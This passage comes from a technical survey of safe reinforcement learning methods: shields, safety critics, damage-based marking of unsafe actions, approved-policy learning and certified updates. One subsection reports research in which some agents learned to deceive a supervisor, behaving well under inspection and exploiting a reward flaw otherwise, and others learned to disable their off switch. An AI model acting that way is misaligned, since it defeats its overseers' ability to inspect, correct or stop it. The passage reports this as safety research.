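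Yang and colleagues remove the mismatch by differentiating the reweighted policy. This is possible because their shield is a smooth function of the policy's probabilities. Their full method, the probabilistic logic policy gradient, moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+_\theta}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^+_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\right].$$

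The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, but following this direction makes the agent safer only if the sign is a plus. The first term raises the return of the policy the agent actually follows. When the rules are uncertain, some unsafe actions get through, and the first term alone would reinforce those that earn high reward. The second term counteracts this by reducing the safety loss from the previous section. It also lets the agent learn from actions it has not tried, because the logic program computes the safety of every available action.

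In the experiments, using both terms led to fewer violations than using either alone. The first term improved safety more in Stars and Pacman, and the second improved it more in Car Racing.

Yang and colleagues state that the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in every state. Each action is then either safe or unsafe, the second term is zero, and the first is an ordinary policy gradient for $\pi^+$. This argument shows that the gradient's direction is correct, but a neural network that follows it can still reach only a local optimum. The result does not apply when the sensors are noisy.

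The rejecting shield in their comparison comes from *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which contains a theorem that seems to contradict them. According to the theorem, a learner that finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will find the best safe policy when a safety check surrounds the environment. Both claims can be true because, with the check outside the agent, the learner records the actions it proposes, which come from the policy it updates. The mismatch arises only when the learner records the executed actions instead.

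### Algorithms that ignore the shield and algorithms that adapt to it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when the learner observes the executed actions. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, to the usual five parts. This function gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Masking is one example of such a function. The function can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent's plans before letting it act.

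Q-learning provably ignores a shield's modifications to the agent's actions. Its update uses the highest value over all actions and does not include $P_A$, which describes the modifications. Its estimates therefore converge to the values the actions would have without a shield. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum, and its two variants differ in which next action they use. "Virtual Sarsa" draws it from the agent's policy and so also ignores modifications. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next executed action, so it accounts for future modifications but ignores any in the current step. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with a high total reward, adapt fully to the modifications.

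Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a task with a flawed reward. The agent can work in simulation or in reality, and in both it can either complete the task or exploit the flaw for one extra point. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent loses 3 points.

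| Algorithm | Choice | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Tries to exploit the flaw, supervisor aborts | $-3$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw where nobody intervenes | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves well in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

The algorithm with the highest reward had learned to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious. In a second test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not.

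The theorem about Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which it cannot do if a strict shield always blocks an action. If the shield always blocks opening the valve at 95 litres, the estimate for that action stays at its initial value instead of approaching the true one. Langlois and Everitt also note that if the learner observes the action before the shield modifies it, and the modification depends only on the state and the chosen action, it becomes part of the environment's dynamics. Q-learning then adapts to the shield.

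### Removing the shield

In the tank example, an agent that credits executed actions will open the valve as soon as someone removes the shield. An agent that credits its proposals values opening and closing equally, so it may open the valve too. A penalty for each blocked proposal can prevent this. With a penalty of 5 points, the estimate for opening falls to $-20.5$, and the agent prefers to close the valve even without the shield.

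Hamilton and colleagues tested every trained agent with the shield on and off. The table shows how often PPO agents with one type of shield completed each task.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with shield | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
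| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

They conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the shield. Whether it happened varied with the random seed, and it was less common with a penalty.

Success rates also don't always show whether an agent depends on its shield. With another type of shield, agents trained without a penalty docked in 83% of 2D runs after the shield was removed, almost as often as before, but they broke the safety limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty broke them about once per run.

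Penalizing an agent for blocked actions does not always work. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some agents lost 100 points for every blocked action. After 270,000 training episodes, they still did worse without the shield than an agent that had never had one. The paper suggests that the penalty came too early for the agents to connect it with the danger, because the shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation later as well as those that cause one immediately. The unshielded agent had learned from actual violations, which a shield is meant to prevent. With the shield on, all the agents performed about equally well.

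*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) explains that agents trained with a shield learn a nearly optimal strategy within its limits, but that an agent given a shield only after training may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield keeps interrupting.

If the shield must be removed, it can be disabled gradually so that the agent can learn to imitate it, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) do in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They recommend this when the shield is too cautious and entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous. During the transition, the agent can take actions that the shield would have blocked, so the method does not suit tasks in which a single violation is catastrophic.

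### Training the agent to avoid intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, an algorithm for agents that will later act without a shield. It starts with a backup policy that is fairly safe from the starting state, and a safety critic $\bar Q(s,a)$ that estimates the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the backup policy. The backup policy takes over when taking the agent's action first would raise the risk by more than $\eta$ compared with using the backup policy right away.

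When the backup policy intervenes, the agent's training data show the run ending there with a reward of $-1$, and leave out what the backup policy does next. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ending the run is a stronger deterrent than a fixed penalty alone, because the agent also loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then learn from these data.

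Suppose the learner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose return in this altered task is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for running $\hat\pi$ without any shield. For small errors, they are

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_G(\pi^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{risk}(\hat\pi) \le \bar Q_0 + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

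$V$ is the expected return from the start, $\pi^*$ is any comparison policy, and $P_G(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that the shield would override it. $\bar Q_0$ is the critic's estimate of the backup policy's risk from the start, and $\sigma$ measures how far the critic may underestimate risk in a single step.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If the shield would override the best policy with probability 0.01, the first bound allows a loss of 2 points plus $\varepsilon$. At a probability of 0.5, it allows a loss of 100, so it guarantees nothing. The second bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is very small, because it adds this shortfall in return directly to a probability of harm. To add no more than 5 percentage points of risk, the learner must come within 0.05 of the best return, which is 0.05% of the maximum. A neural network may achieve this, but there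 is usually no way to check.

In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods for constrained problems, and the finished policies performed well without the shield.

### When a shield costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a shield need not reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn. Their learner credits the proposed action, which makes the shield part of the environment. If the shield turns a proposal $a$ in state $s$ into $\phi(s,a)$, the agent faces a new decision process with

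$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

With the shield in place, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here. The agent can get as much reward as the best safe policy, because the shield leaves that policy's actions unchanged, but it can't get more, because every executed action is safe. The best policy for the shielded process, run through the same shield, is therefore also the best safe policy for the original task.

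The proof assumes that the agent starts in a recoverable state and that the shield never changes. The shield must also be perfect, meaning that it blocks an action if and only if the action could lead out of the set of recoverable states. The cart's full braking rule meets this condition, but the creeping rule, which limits the cart to a speed of 1, does not. By the same reasoning, an agent under the creeping rule can still learn the best policy that the rule permits, but a faster safe policy may earn more reward.

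This result is compatible with the evidence on dependence, because it holds only if the shield stays on after training. It also agrees with SAILR's bound on lost reward, because a perfect shield never overrides the best safe policy, so $P_G$ is zero for that policy.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They had no perfect shield, so they trained a fallback policy and a safety critic in the simulator and built two shields from them. The first shield needs an environment model because it simulates what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed the fallback policy. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and on the circle task its agent learned faster and earned more reward than an unshielded one. The second shield relied only on the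 critic's estimates. Its agent committed fewer violations than the unshielded agent and one trained with a standard constrained method, but errors in the critic still allowed some.

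## Learning which actions lead to unsafe states

An expert can tell whether a cart has hit a wall without knowing where it had to start braking. If the expert labels only the crashes, the agent has to learn which actions lead to them, and without a model of the environment it can do this only from its own transitions.

### Marking actions from damage alone

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, describe a learner that needs only one extra piece of information per step, a damage signal $D$. The signal is 1 if the step caused harm and 0 otherwise. The learner converts it to $\log(1-D)$, which is 0 for a harmless step and $-\infty$ for a harmful one, and adds up these values over the future:

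$$B^*(s,a) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D_1) + \log(1-D_2) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $D_k$ is the signal at the $k$-th step from now, and the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ before following policy $\pi$. Any chance of damage makes this expectation $-\infty$, so $B^*$ is 0 if some policy can avoid damage with certainty after action $a$ in state $s$, and $-\infty$ otherwise. The actions with $B^*=0$ are therefore the ones certain to keep the agent in recoverable states, which are the actions a perfect shield allows.

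The learner starts with $B=0$ everywhere and so permits every action. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with damage $d$, it makes the update

$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

The learner permanently marks an action with $-\infty$ if the action caused damage or led to a state in which every action was already marked.

Suppose the cart starts at distance 5 and speed 3, written (5, 3), and can only coast or brake. Coasting takes it to (2, 3). Coasting again hits the wall, while braking leads to (0, 2), where both actions hit the wall. The learner chooses at random among unmarked actions and updates $B$ after every step. Its first five runs might go like this:

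| Run | At (5, 3) | At (2, 3) | At (0, 2) | New mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast | Brake | Brake | Braking at (0, 2) |
| 2 | Coast | Brake | Coast | Coasting at (0, 2) |
| 3 | Coast | Brake | Either | Braking at (2, 3) |
| 4 | Coast | Coast | | Coasting at (2, 3) |
| 5 | Coast | Either | Either, if reached | Coasting at (5, 3) |

All five runs end in a crash. In run 3, the learner marks braking at (2, 3) as soon as the cart reaches (0, 2), but by then the cart cannot stop. From run 6 on, the only unmarked action at the start is braking, which takes the cart to (3, 2). The cart can stop from there, but the learner may still crash twice more because it has not yet marked coasting at (1, 2) or at (0, 1). The crashes in runs 3 and 5 add no information. If the learner stored its transitions and repeated the updates after each crash, it would need only three crashes to rule out coasting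 at the start.

The learner never marks a safe action as unsafe, because a safe action never causes damage and never leads to a state where every action is unsafe. Until the learner has found every unsafe action, however, its rule permits some of them.

Castellano and colleagues also prove that safety and reward can be learned separately. If damage counts as $-\infty$, the value of an action is its ordinary expected return plus $B$, which is 0 for safe actions and $-\infty$ for unsafe ones, so no reward can compensate for an unsafe action. The learner can therefore find $B$ without using rewards and reuse it for other tasks in the same environment. Q-learning can add $B$ to each estimate after its usual update, so that the maximum over next actions excludes those marked unsafe.

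In a simulated test, a robot had to cross a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Castellano and colleagues divided its positions, headings and actions into 28,224 state-action pairs and let the learner explore for two million episodes, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. They then trained two Q-learning agents to reach a goal, one of them restricted to unmarked actions. After both 20,000 and 50,000 training episodes, the restricted agent reached the goal in all 100 test runs and the other agent in 49. These training counts exclude the two million episodes spent learning $B$, and the paper does not report how many of those ended in a collision.

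### How many trials and how many crashes

Let $T$ be the number of transitions the learner samples before it has marked every unsafe pair. Castellano and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, the logarithm is natural, and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The lag $L$ is the longest that damage can take to appear once it has become unavoidable. To define $L$ exactly, the paper sorts the irrecoverable states into layers and counts the layers. In the first layer, every action risks immediate damage. In the second, every action risks leading to the first, and so on.

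The full cart has 101 distances, 11 speeds and 3 actions, which makes 3,333 state-action pairs. Its moves are deterministic, so $\rho=1$. At its top speed of 10, it can take nine steps to hit the wall after a crash becomes unavoidable, so $L=9$. The bound is $10 \times 3{,}333 \times 8.11$, or about 270,000 samples. If the motor ignores one acceleration command in ten, $\rho$ falls to 0.1 and the bound rises to 2.7 million.

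Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. Without random failures, the learner crashes the cart exactly 165 times. Of the 3,333 pairs, 165 lead straight into the wall, and the learner has to try each of these once to mark it, then never tries it again. It can mark the other 495 unsafe pairs without crashing, because they lead to states in which it has already marked every action.

This count and the bound both assume that the learner can sample any state-action pair, which would require placing the cart at any chosen distance and speed before each step. A simulator allows this, but a real cart has to drive to each state and can crash when leaving it, as in runs 3 and 5. A learner that can query a simulator this way is also not strictly model-free.

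The learner also cannot tell when it has marked every unsafe pair. To be 99% sure that it has, it needs up to 5.6 times as many samples as the bound on the average number, or about 1.5 million for the cart. Calculating that number requires $\rho$ and $L$, which are properties of the dynamics.

Even so, finding the unsafe actions takes far less data than finding the best policy, because a single harmful outcome proves that an action is unsafe, whereas estimating an average return takes many samples. According to Castellano and colleagues, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a million samples for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$. For the cart, the corresponding factor for finding unsafe actions is $(L+1)/\rho=10$.

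The expected number of unsafe actions tried during training is finite but not zero. Castellano and colleagues write that because their approach is model-free, "unsafe events during training are unavoidable". The same is true of any learner that can learn which actions are harmful only by trying them.

### Estimating the probability of harm

If the brakes fail one time in ten, no moving cart is strictly recoverable, so this learner would eventually mark every action that leaves the cart moving as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues can relax the requirement by allowing up to $M$ harmful events per run and including the number still allowed in the state, but the limit must still hold with certainty. Their method also needs a table of states, which is impractical for camera images.

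A safety critic avoids both problems by using a neural network to estimate the chance of future harm. Ascari and colleagues use a safety critic over options, although theirs learns from an expert's rules. Unlike the table of marks, a network can both overestimate and underestimate risk, and underestimating it is more dangerous.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk. In addition to the usual temporal-difference updates, training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. Actions the agent has rarely tried therefore get higher risk estimates than the data alone would suggest.

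Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy. It executes the least risky of those whose estimated risk is below a threshold $\epsilon$, or the least risky of all if none qualifies. The threshold depends on recent failures:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per run and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the last batch of runs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, $\epsilon$ is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds 3%, $\epsilon$ becomes negative and no action qualifies, so the agent always takes the least risky action it has drawn.

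Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, such as pushing an upright block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Failures still occurred even with $\chi$ set to zero, mainly at the start of training, when the critic was inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

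They also prove that if $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so training 100 times as long can cause about ten times as many failures. This is weaker than the result for the table of marks, where the expected number of unsafe actions stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.

Sue and colleagues leave the learning algorithm unchanged and instead design a reward that separates recoverable from irrecoverable states. Each step outside the unsafe region earns between 0 and 1, and more the farther the agent is from that region. Entering the region at time $t$ costs

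$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

The penalty grows with time because discounting would otherwise make the penalty for a distant crash too small. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and a crash is unavoidable but 200 steps away. With a fixed penalty of 100, the agent could collect discounted rewards of up to 87 before the crash, while the discounted penalty would be only 13, so the state would look safe. The growing penalty is always worth 100 when discounted to the start of the run, which is more than the discounted sum of any earlier rewards. Irrecoverable states therefore have negative values and recoverable ones have positive values. After 500 steps the penalty is about 15,000, and because it has no upper limit, training runs need a maximum length.

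The filter allows an action if its Q-value is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q-value. With the exact Q-function and deterministic dynamics, a threshold of zero keeps the agent in recoverable states forever. This is not guaranteed with a learned Q-function, so Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter works in tests.

They compared methods on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without entering a circle in the middle of the map.

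| Method | Runs without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.7% | 46.4 |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 85.5% | 13.4 |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | 100% | −2.1 |
| Adjustable penalty | 100% | 2.8 |
| Safety filter | 100% | 7.1 |

The filter received the highest reward of the three methods that had no violations. It also worked with policies it had not trained alongside: with the filter, a random policy had no violations and a PPO policy completed 98.8% of its runs safely. All these results are for fully trained filters, with a threshold chosen by trying many values. Sue and colleagues do not count the violations during training.

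In a physical test, the filter kept a soft silicone limb from bending more than 30 degrees. But the filter had learned in a simulator fitted to recorded movements, so the test was not model-free. The simulator's predictions were typically off by 15 degrees, and the filter worked on the real limb only with a very cautious threshold.

### How critic errors affect a guarantee

*ProSh* provides a guarantee that depends explicitly on its critic's accuracy. It limits the expected cost of a run and adds the remaining limit, or risk budget, to the state. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. The agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget for each, and the shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. If the average of these budgets exceeds the agent's remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated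 cost.

Leaving out discounting, let $t$ be the expected cost of the proposal, $x$ the remaining budget and $b$ the cost of the safest action. The shield chooses the safest action with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{t-x}{t-b}.$$

If the proposal has an expected cost of 0.4, the safest action has an expected cost of 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, then $\lambda$ is about 0.86. The agent takes the safest action about 86% of the time and follows its own proposal the other 14%, so its average cost equals the budget.

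Mixing lets the agent reach the limit on expected cost instead of staying below it. In the paper's example, one choice has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best permitted policy picks each choice with probability 0.5, but a classical shield would always block the first. The paper proves that this kind of mixing loses no reward in deterministic environments, up to an error that depends on the critic, and leaves stochastic environments to future work.

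Let $\Delta_b$ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs and $x_0$ the initial budget. The expected cost of a shielded policy is then at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

The constants vary slightly between the paper's statements of this result. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, a critic error of 0.01 can increase the expected cost by as much as 2. That may be acceptable if the budget is 10. If the budget is 0.1 crashes per run, the critic must be accurate to within 0.0005 to keep the expected number of crashes below 0.2, which is still twice the budget.

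The bound applies at every stage of training, but it guarantees little at the start, when the critic has learned almost nothing. The paper lists conditions under which $\Delta_b$ shrinks to zero. For a table of states, these conditions include sufficient exploration, which means trying dangerous actions too. The bound depends on the worst error, and a neural network may be accurate on average but badly wrong about situations that were rare in training.

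*ProSh* compares its method with five others on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. In two running tasks, the method's average cost stayed below the limit of 10 throughout training, and in two circling tasks it did so after a few steps. The method did less well in two tasks that involved driving to a goal past hazards, where the limit was 5. The paper counts it as unsafe in one, and in the other its average cost exceeded the limit once the standard deviation was added.

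PPO-Saute was the only competing method that was safer overall. It received almost no reward in the goal tasks but the highest reward in one of the running tasks. The paper describes several of its own results as "absolute safety", by which it means an average cost below 10, which does not rule out violations. It plots costs per run and does not give the total number of violations.

### Turning rules about time into rewards

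If the expert forbids a sequence of events instead of a state, a monitor like the hospital robot's can detect violations, and the agent can use the monitor's state to learn which actions make a violation likely.

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, turn the monitor's output into a reward whose return approximates the probability of staying safe. The agent earns a small reward $r$ at every step until it breaks the rule, with a discount factor of $1-r$. If it never breaks the rule, its return is

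$$r + (1-r)r + (1-r)^2r + \dots = 1.$$

If an agent earns the reward $r$ for only $N$ steps, its return is $1-(1-r)^N$. With $r=0.0001$, this is about 0.01 for 100 steps but 0.63 for 10,000 steps. The reward must therefore be small enough that the return stays close to zero even when a violation happens late.

The agent learns a second Q-function for a task that is also written in temporal logic, and a third for ordinary rewards. It keeps the actions with the best safety values, narrows these to those best for the task, and uses ordinary rewards to choose among the actions that remain.

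Putting safety before the task changes the choice of route in a test on a small grid, where the robot slips sideways in 20% of its moves. The safety rule forbids the robot to spend two steps in a row in a certain cell, and the task is to reach the right-hand side and keep visiting one of the cells there. A route through the restricted cell always completes the task but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2. Another route never breaks the rule, but the robot gets stuck with probability 0.36. If the two requirements form a single objective, the first route is better because it satisfies both with probability 0.8 rather than 0.64, but an agent that puts safety first takes the second route.

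Bozkurt and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to such a policy if its settings are small enough, and in the test it learned to avoid the restricted cell. Training took about 134 million steps on a grid of 30 cells. The algorithm did not prevent unsafe actions during training, because the agent began by choosing half of its actions at random, including actions it already estimated to be unsafe.

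*RECREG* adds a shield to this kind of learning. It has three versions for small state spaces. The first is given the transition probabilities, the second estimates them from data, and the third, the only model-free one, learns a safety critic directly from experience. Another version, for images, learns a model of the environment.

In the model-free version, the critic estimates the chance of breaking the rule within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows a backup policy. The backup policy learns at the same time to minimize this chance. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the current step, the backup policy acts instead. The learner also gives the rejected action a value of zero. Since rewards are never negative, the agent has no reason to prefer it to a permitted action.

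The limits for the individual steps add up to the total risk allowed. If the total is 5% over 100 steps, each step could have a limit of 0.05%. This avoids the problem in Könighofer and colleagues' four-step example, where the shield allowed a 10% risk at every step. But such small limits are hard to check from experience. An action with a 0.1% risk exceeds that limit but causes harm only once in 1,000 attempts on average, so the critic needs thousands of attempts to classify it reliably.

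When the transition probabilities are known, the shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit from the first step. The model-free version provably converges to a policy that meets the limit, but before then its critic may allow actions that are too risky. In tests on grid worlds and similar small tasks, *RECREG* reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in larger state spaces. These results are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they leave out early training, when the critic had learned the least.

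## Safety specified by approved behaviour, safe data and human vetoes

Experts cannot always list every constraint in advance, as with the facility managers in the commercial cooling trials. They can still approve a controller that has worked for years, hand over records of safe operation, or watch the agent and stop it before it does something unacceptable. The agent then needs no written rule and, unlike the safety critics in the previous section, does not have to cause harm to learn about it. However, the expert's approval covers only the situations that came up.

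### Learning from an approved policy

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), an approved policy $\pi_b$ chooses every action during training. The agent learns Q-values from the resulting transitions, and its own policy takes over only after training. The approved policy can be a hand-written controller or a neural network that imitates recorded safe behaviour. It need not be good at the task, but it must be random enough to try different actions. Lim and colleagues assume that $\pi_b$ never leaves the safe set, in which case training causes no harm, however badly the agent learns.

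An agent that never sees harm can easily overvalue actions it has never seen, like the shielded agent whose estimate for opening the tank's valve at 95 litres never changed. Suppose the approved policy never opens the valve at that level, and the agent's estimates start at zero. The estimate for closing the valve falls to its correct value of $-20$, but the estimate for opening it stays at 0, and Q-learning uses the higher of the two. A neural network can also overvalue unseen actions by extrapolating from those it has seen.

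Lim and colleagues counter this with a penalty for departing from the approved policy. When the agent receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, it moves its old estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_\pi \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\,Q(s',a) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi_b\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence becomes infinite if $\pi$ uses an action to which the approved policy gives probability zero, so the formula uses a smoothed version,

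$$\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_b(a \mid s) + \frac{\eta}{|A|},$$

which mixes in a small share $\eta$ of random choice among the $|A|$ actions. The maximum then has an exact solution:

$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_a \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the agent uses 2 units of energy and arrives at 95 litres, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The smoothed policy opens the valve with probability 0.005 and closes it with probability 0.995. For $\lambda = 5$, the sum is $0.005 \times e^{0} + 0.995 \times e^{-4} = 0.0232$. Its logarithm is $-3.76$, so the target is $-2 + 0.9 \times 5 \times (-3.76) = -18.9$. The correct value is $-2 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -20$.

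After training, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. The last column of the table applies this formula at 95 litres.

| Method | Target | Final probability of opening the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | $-2$ | 100% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | $-6.8$ | almost 100% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | $-18.9$ | 22% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | $-19.7$ | 3.6% |

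A larger $\lambda$ brings the target closer to the correct value, but it also keeps the agent closer to the approved policy, which may be mediocre. No value of $\lambda$ reduces the probability of opening the valve to zero, because smoothing gives every action some probability. The method therefore does not guarantee that the final policy stays within the safe set. Lim and colleagues remark that smoothing does not affect safety because the smoothed policy never acts in the environment. That is true during training, but the policy that the agent uses afterwards contains $\tilde\pi_b$ as a factor.

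With a finite list of actions, the designer could leave out the smoothing. The closed-form formula for the target still works when some probabilities are zero, and the final policy then uses only actions that the approved policy uses. Those actions form a specification, which is sound and closed if the approved policy has no chance of causing harm. The earlier proof then applies to any policy that stays within the specification. This does not help when the approved policy is a neural network that gives every action some probability.

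Lim and colleagues prove that repeated updates with exact averages have a single solution, and that the final policy is the best compromise between reward and closeness to the smoothed policy, but neither result puts an upper limit on the chance of harm.

### Tests with a frozen lake and a pole

In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid to reach a goal without stepping into holes. The hand-written approved policy never moves into a hole and prefers good routes. Over five runs, both ordinary Q-learning and the new method learned to reach the goal more often than the approved policy. The new method learned faster and varied less between runs. But FrozenLake is an easy test of overvaluation, because reaching the goal earns 1 while falling into a hole earns 0 and ends the episode, so the initial estimate of zero is already correct for a step into a hole.

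For CartPole, Lim and colleagues called a state unsafe if the pole leaned more than 9 degrees. The approved policy was a neural network that either imitated a standard feedback controller or was fitted to a dataset of that controller's safe runs. They compared the method with ordinary deep Q-learning and five algorithms for learning from fixed datasets.

| Actions | Approved policy | Result of the new method |
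|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Imitates the controller | Optimal |
| Left or right | Estimated from safe data | Optimal |
| Continuous force | Imitates the controller | Stable, good performance |
| Continuous force | Estimated from safe data | Poor performance, inaccurate values |

Most competing algorithms failed or were unstable with two actions. When the forces were continuous and the policy was estimated from data, some of them did better than the new method, which was safe but too cautious to balance the pole well. Lim and colleagues blame errors in the estimated policy. Because the method stays close to that policy, it cannot easily recover from a poor estimate. This limits its use where experts have only records to offer. A hospital with old patient files, for example, cannot generate fresh data the way an engineer with a working controller can.

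To compare safety, Lim and colleagues grouped trained policies by the reward they earned. At most reward levels, the new method had a smaller maximum lean and a lower share of runs beyond 9 degrees than its competitors. These results describe the learned policies, not the approved policy that collected the data. With continuous forces, some versions of the approved policy add normally distributed noise to the force the controller chooses. Any sequence of pushes is then possible, including one that topples the pole, so the assumption that the policy never leaves the safe set cannot hold exactly. In practice, Lim and colleagues accept a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

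If no approved policy exists, engineers can train one where harm does not matter. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "guide" in a laboratory or simulator, using only a signal for safety violations and an incentive to explore. A "student" then learns the real task, imitating the guide while the student is still unreliable. In one version, the guide takes over when the student becomes unsafe. If the laboratory preserves the safety-relevant dynamics, a guide that keeps average safety violations per run within the limit there will also do so in reality, though individual runs may exceed the limit.

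A simpler approach is to train only the trigger and write the safe policy by hand. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide freely with a moving obstacle in a small practice grid. A classifier learned to recognise states within two steps of a collision. When it detected such a state in larger grids, it handed control to a fixed policy that waits or steps out of the obstacle's path. Collisions became much rarer, but the classifier was right only 92% of the time.

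### Certifying policy updates in advance

An agent that starts out safe may lose its safe behaviour when it learns something new. For example, a delivery robot that moves to a second building may forget where the stairs are in the first. SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues, replaces the soft penalty of Safe-Support Q-Learning with a hard limit on how much the policy network's weights may change.

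The method requires a trained policy that is safe on the old task and a function $U(s,a)$ that labels every unsafe action in that task. It first lists every state with at least one unsafe action. Each of these states must also have at least one safe action, and after training the agent must always take its most probable action.

SafeAdapt then looks for a box around the current weights, defined by a range of permitted values for each weight, in which every network prefers a safe action in every listed state. The preferred action is hard to check directly because it can change abruptly when a weight changes slightly, so the method adds up the probabilities of all safe actions instead. If no listed state has more than $M$ safe actions, a total above $M/(M+1)$ in every listed state guarantees that the network prefers a safe action in each one.

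With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions have a total probability above 2/3, at least one of them has more than 1/3 and the unsafe action has less, so the most probable action is safe. A total below the threshold does not show whether the most probable action is safe. For example, if the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23, their total is 0.61, but the unsafe action is the most probable at 0.39.

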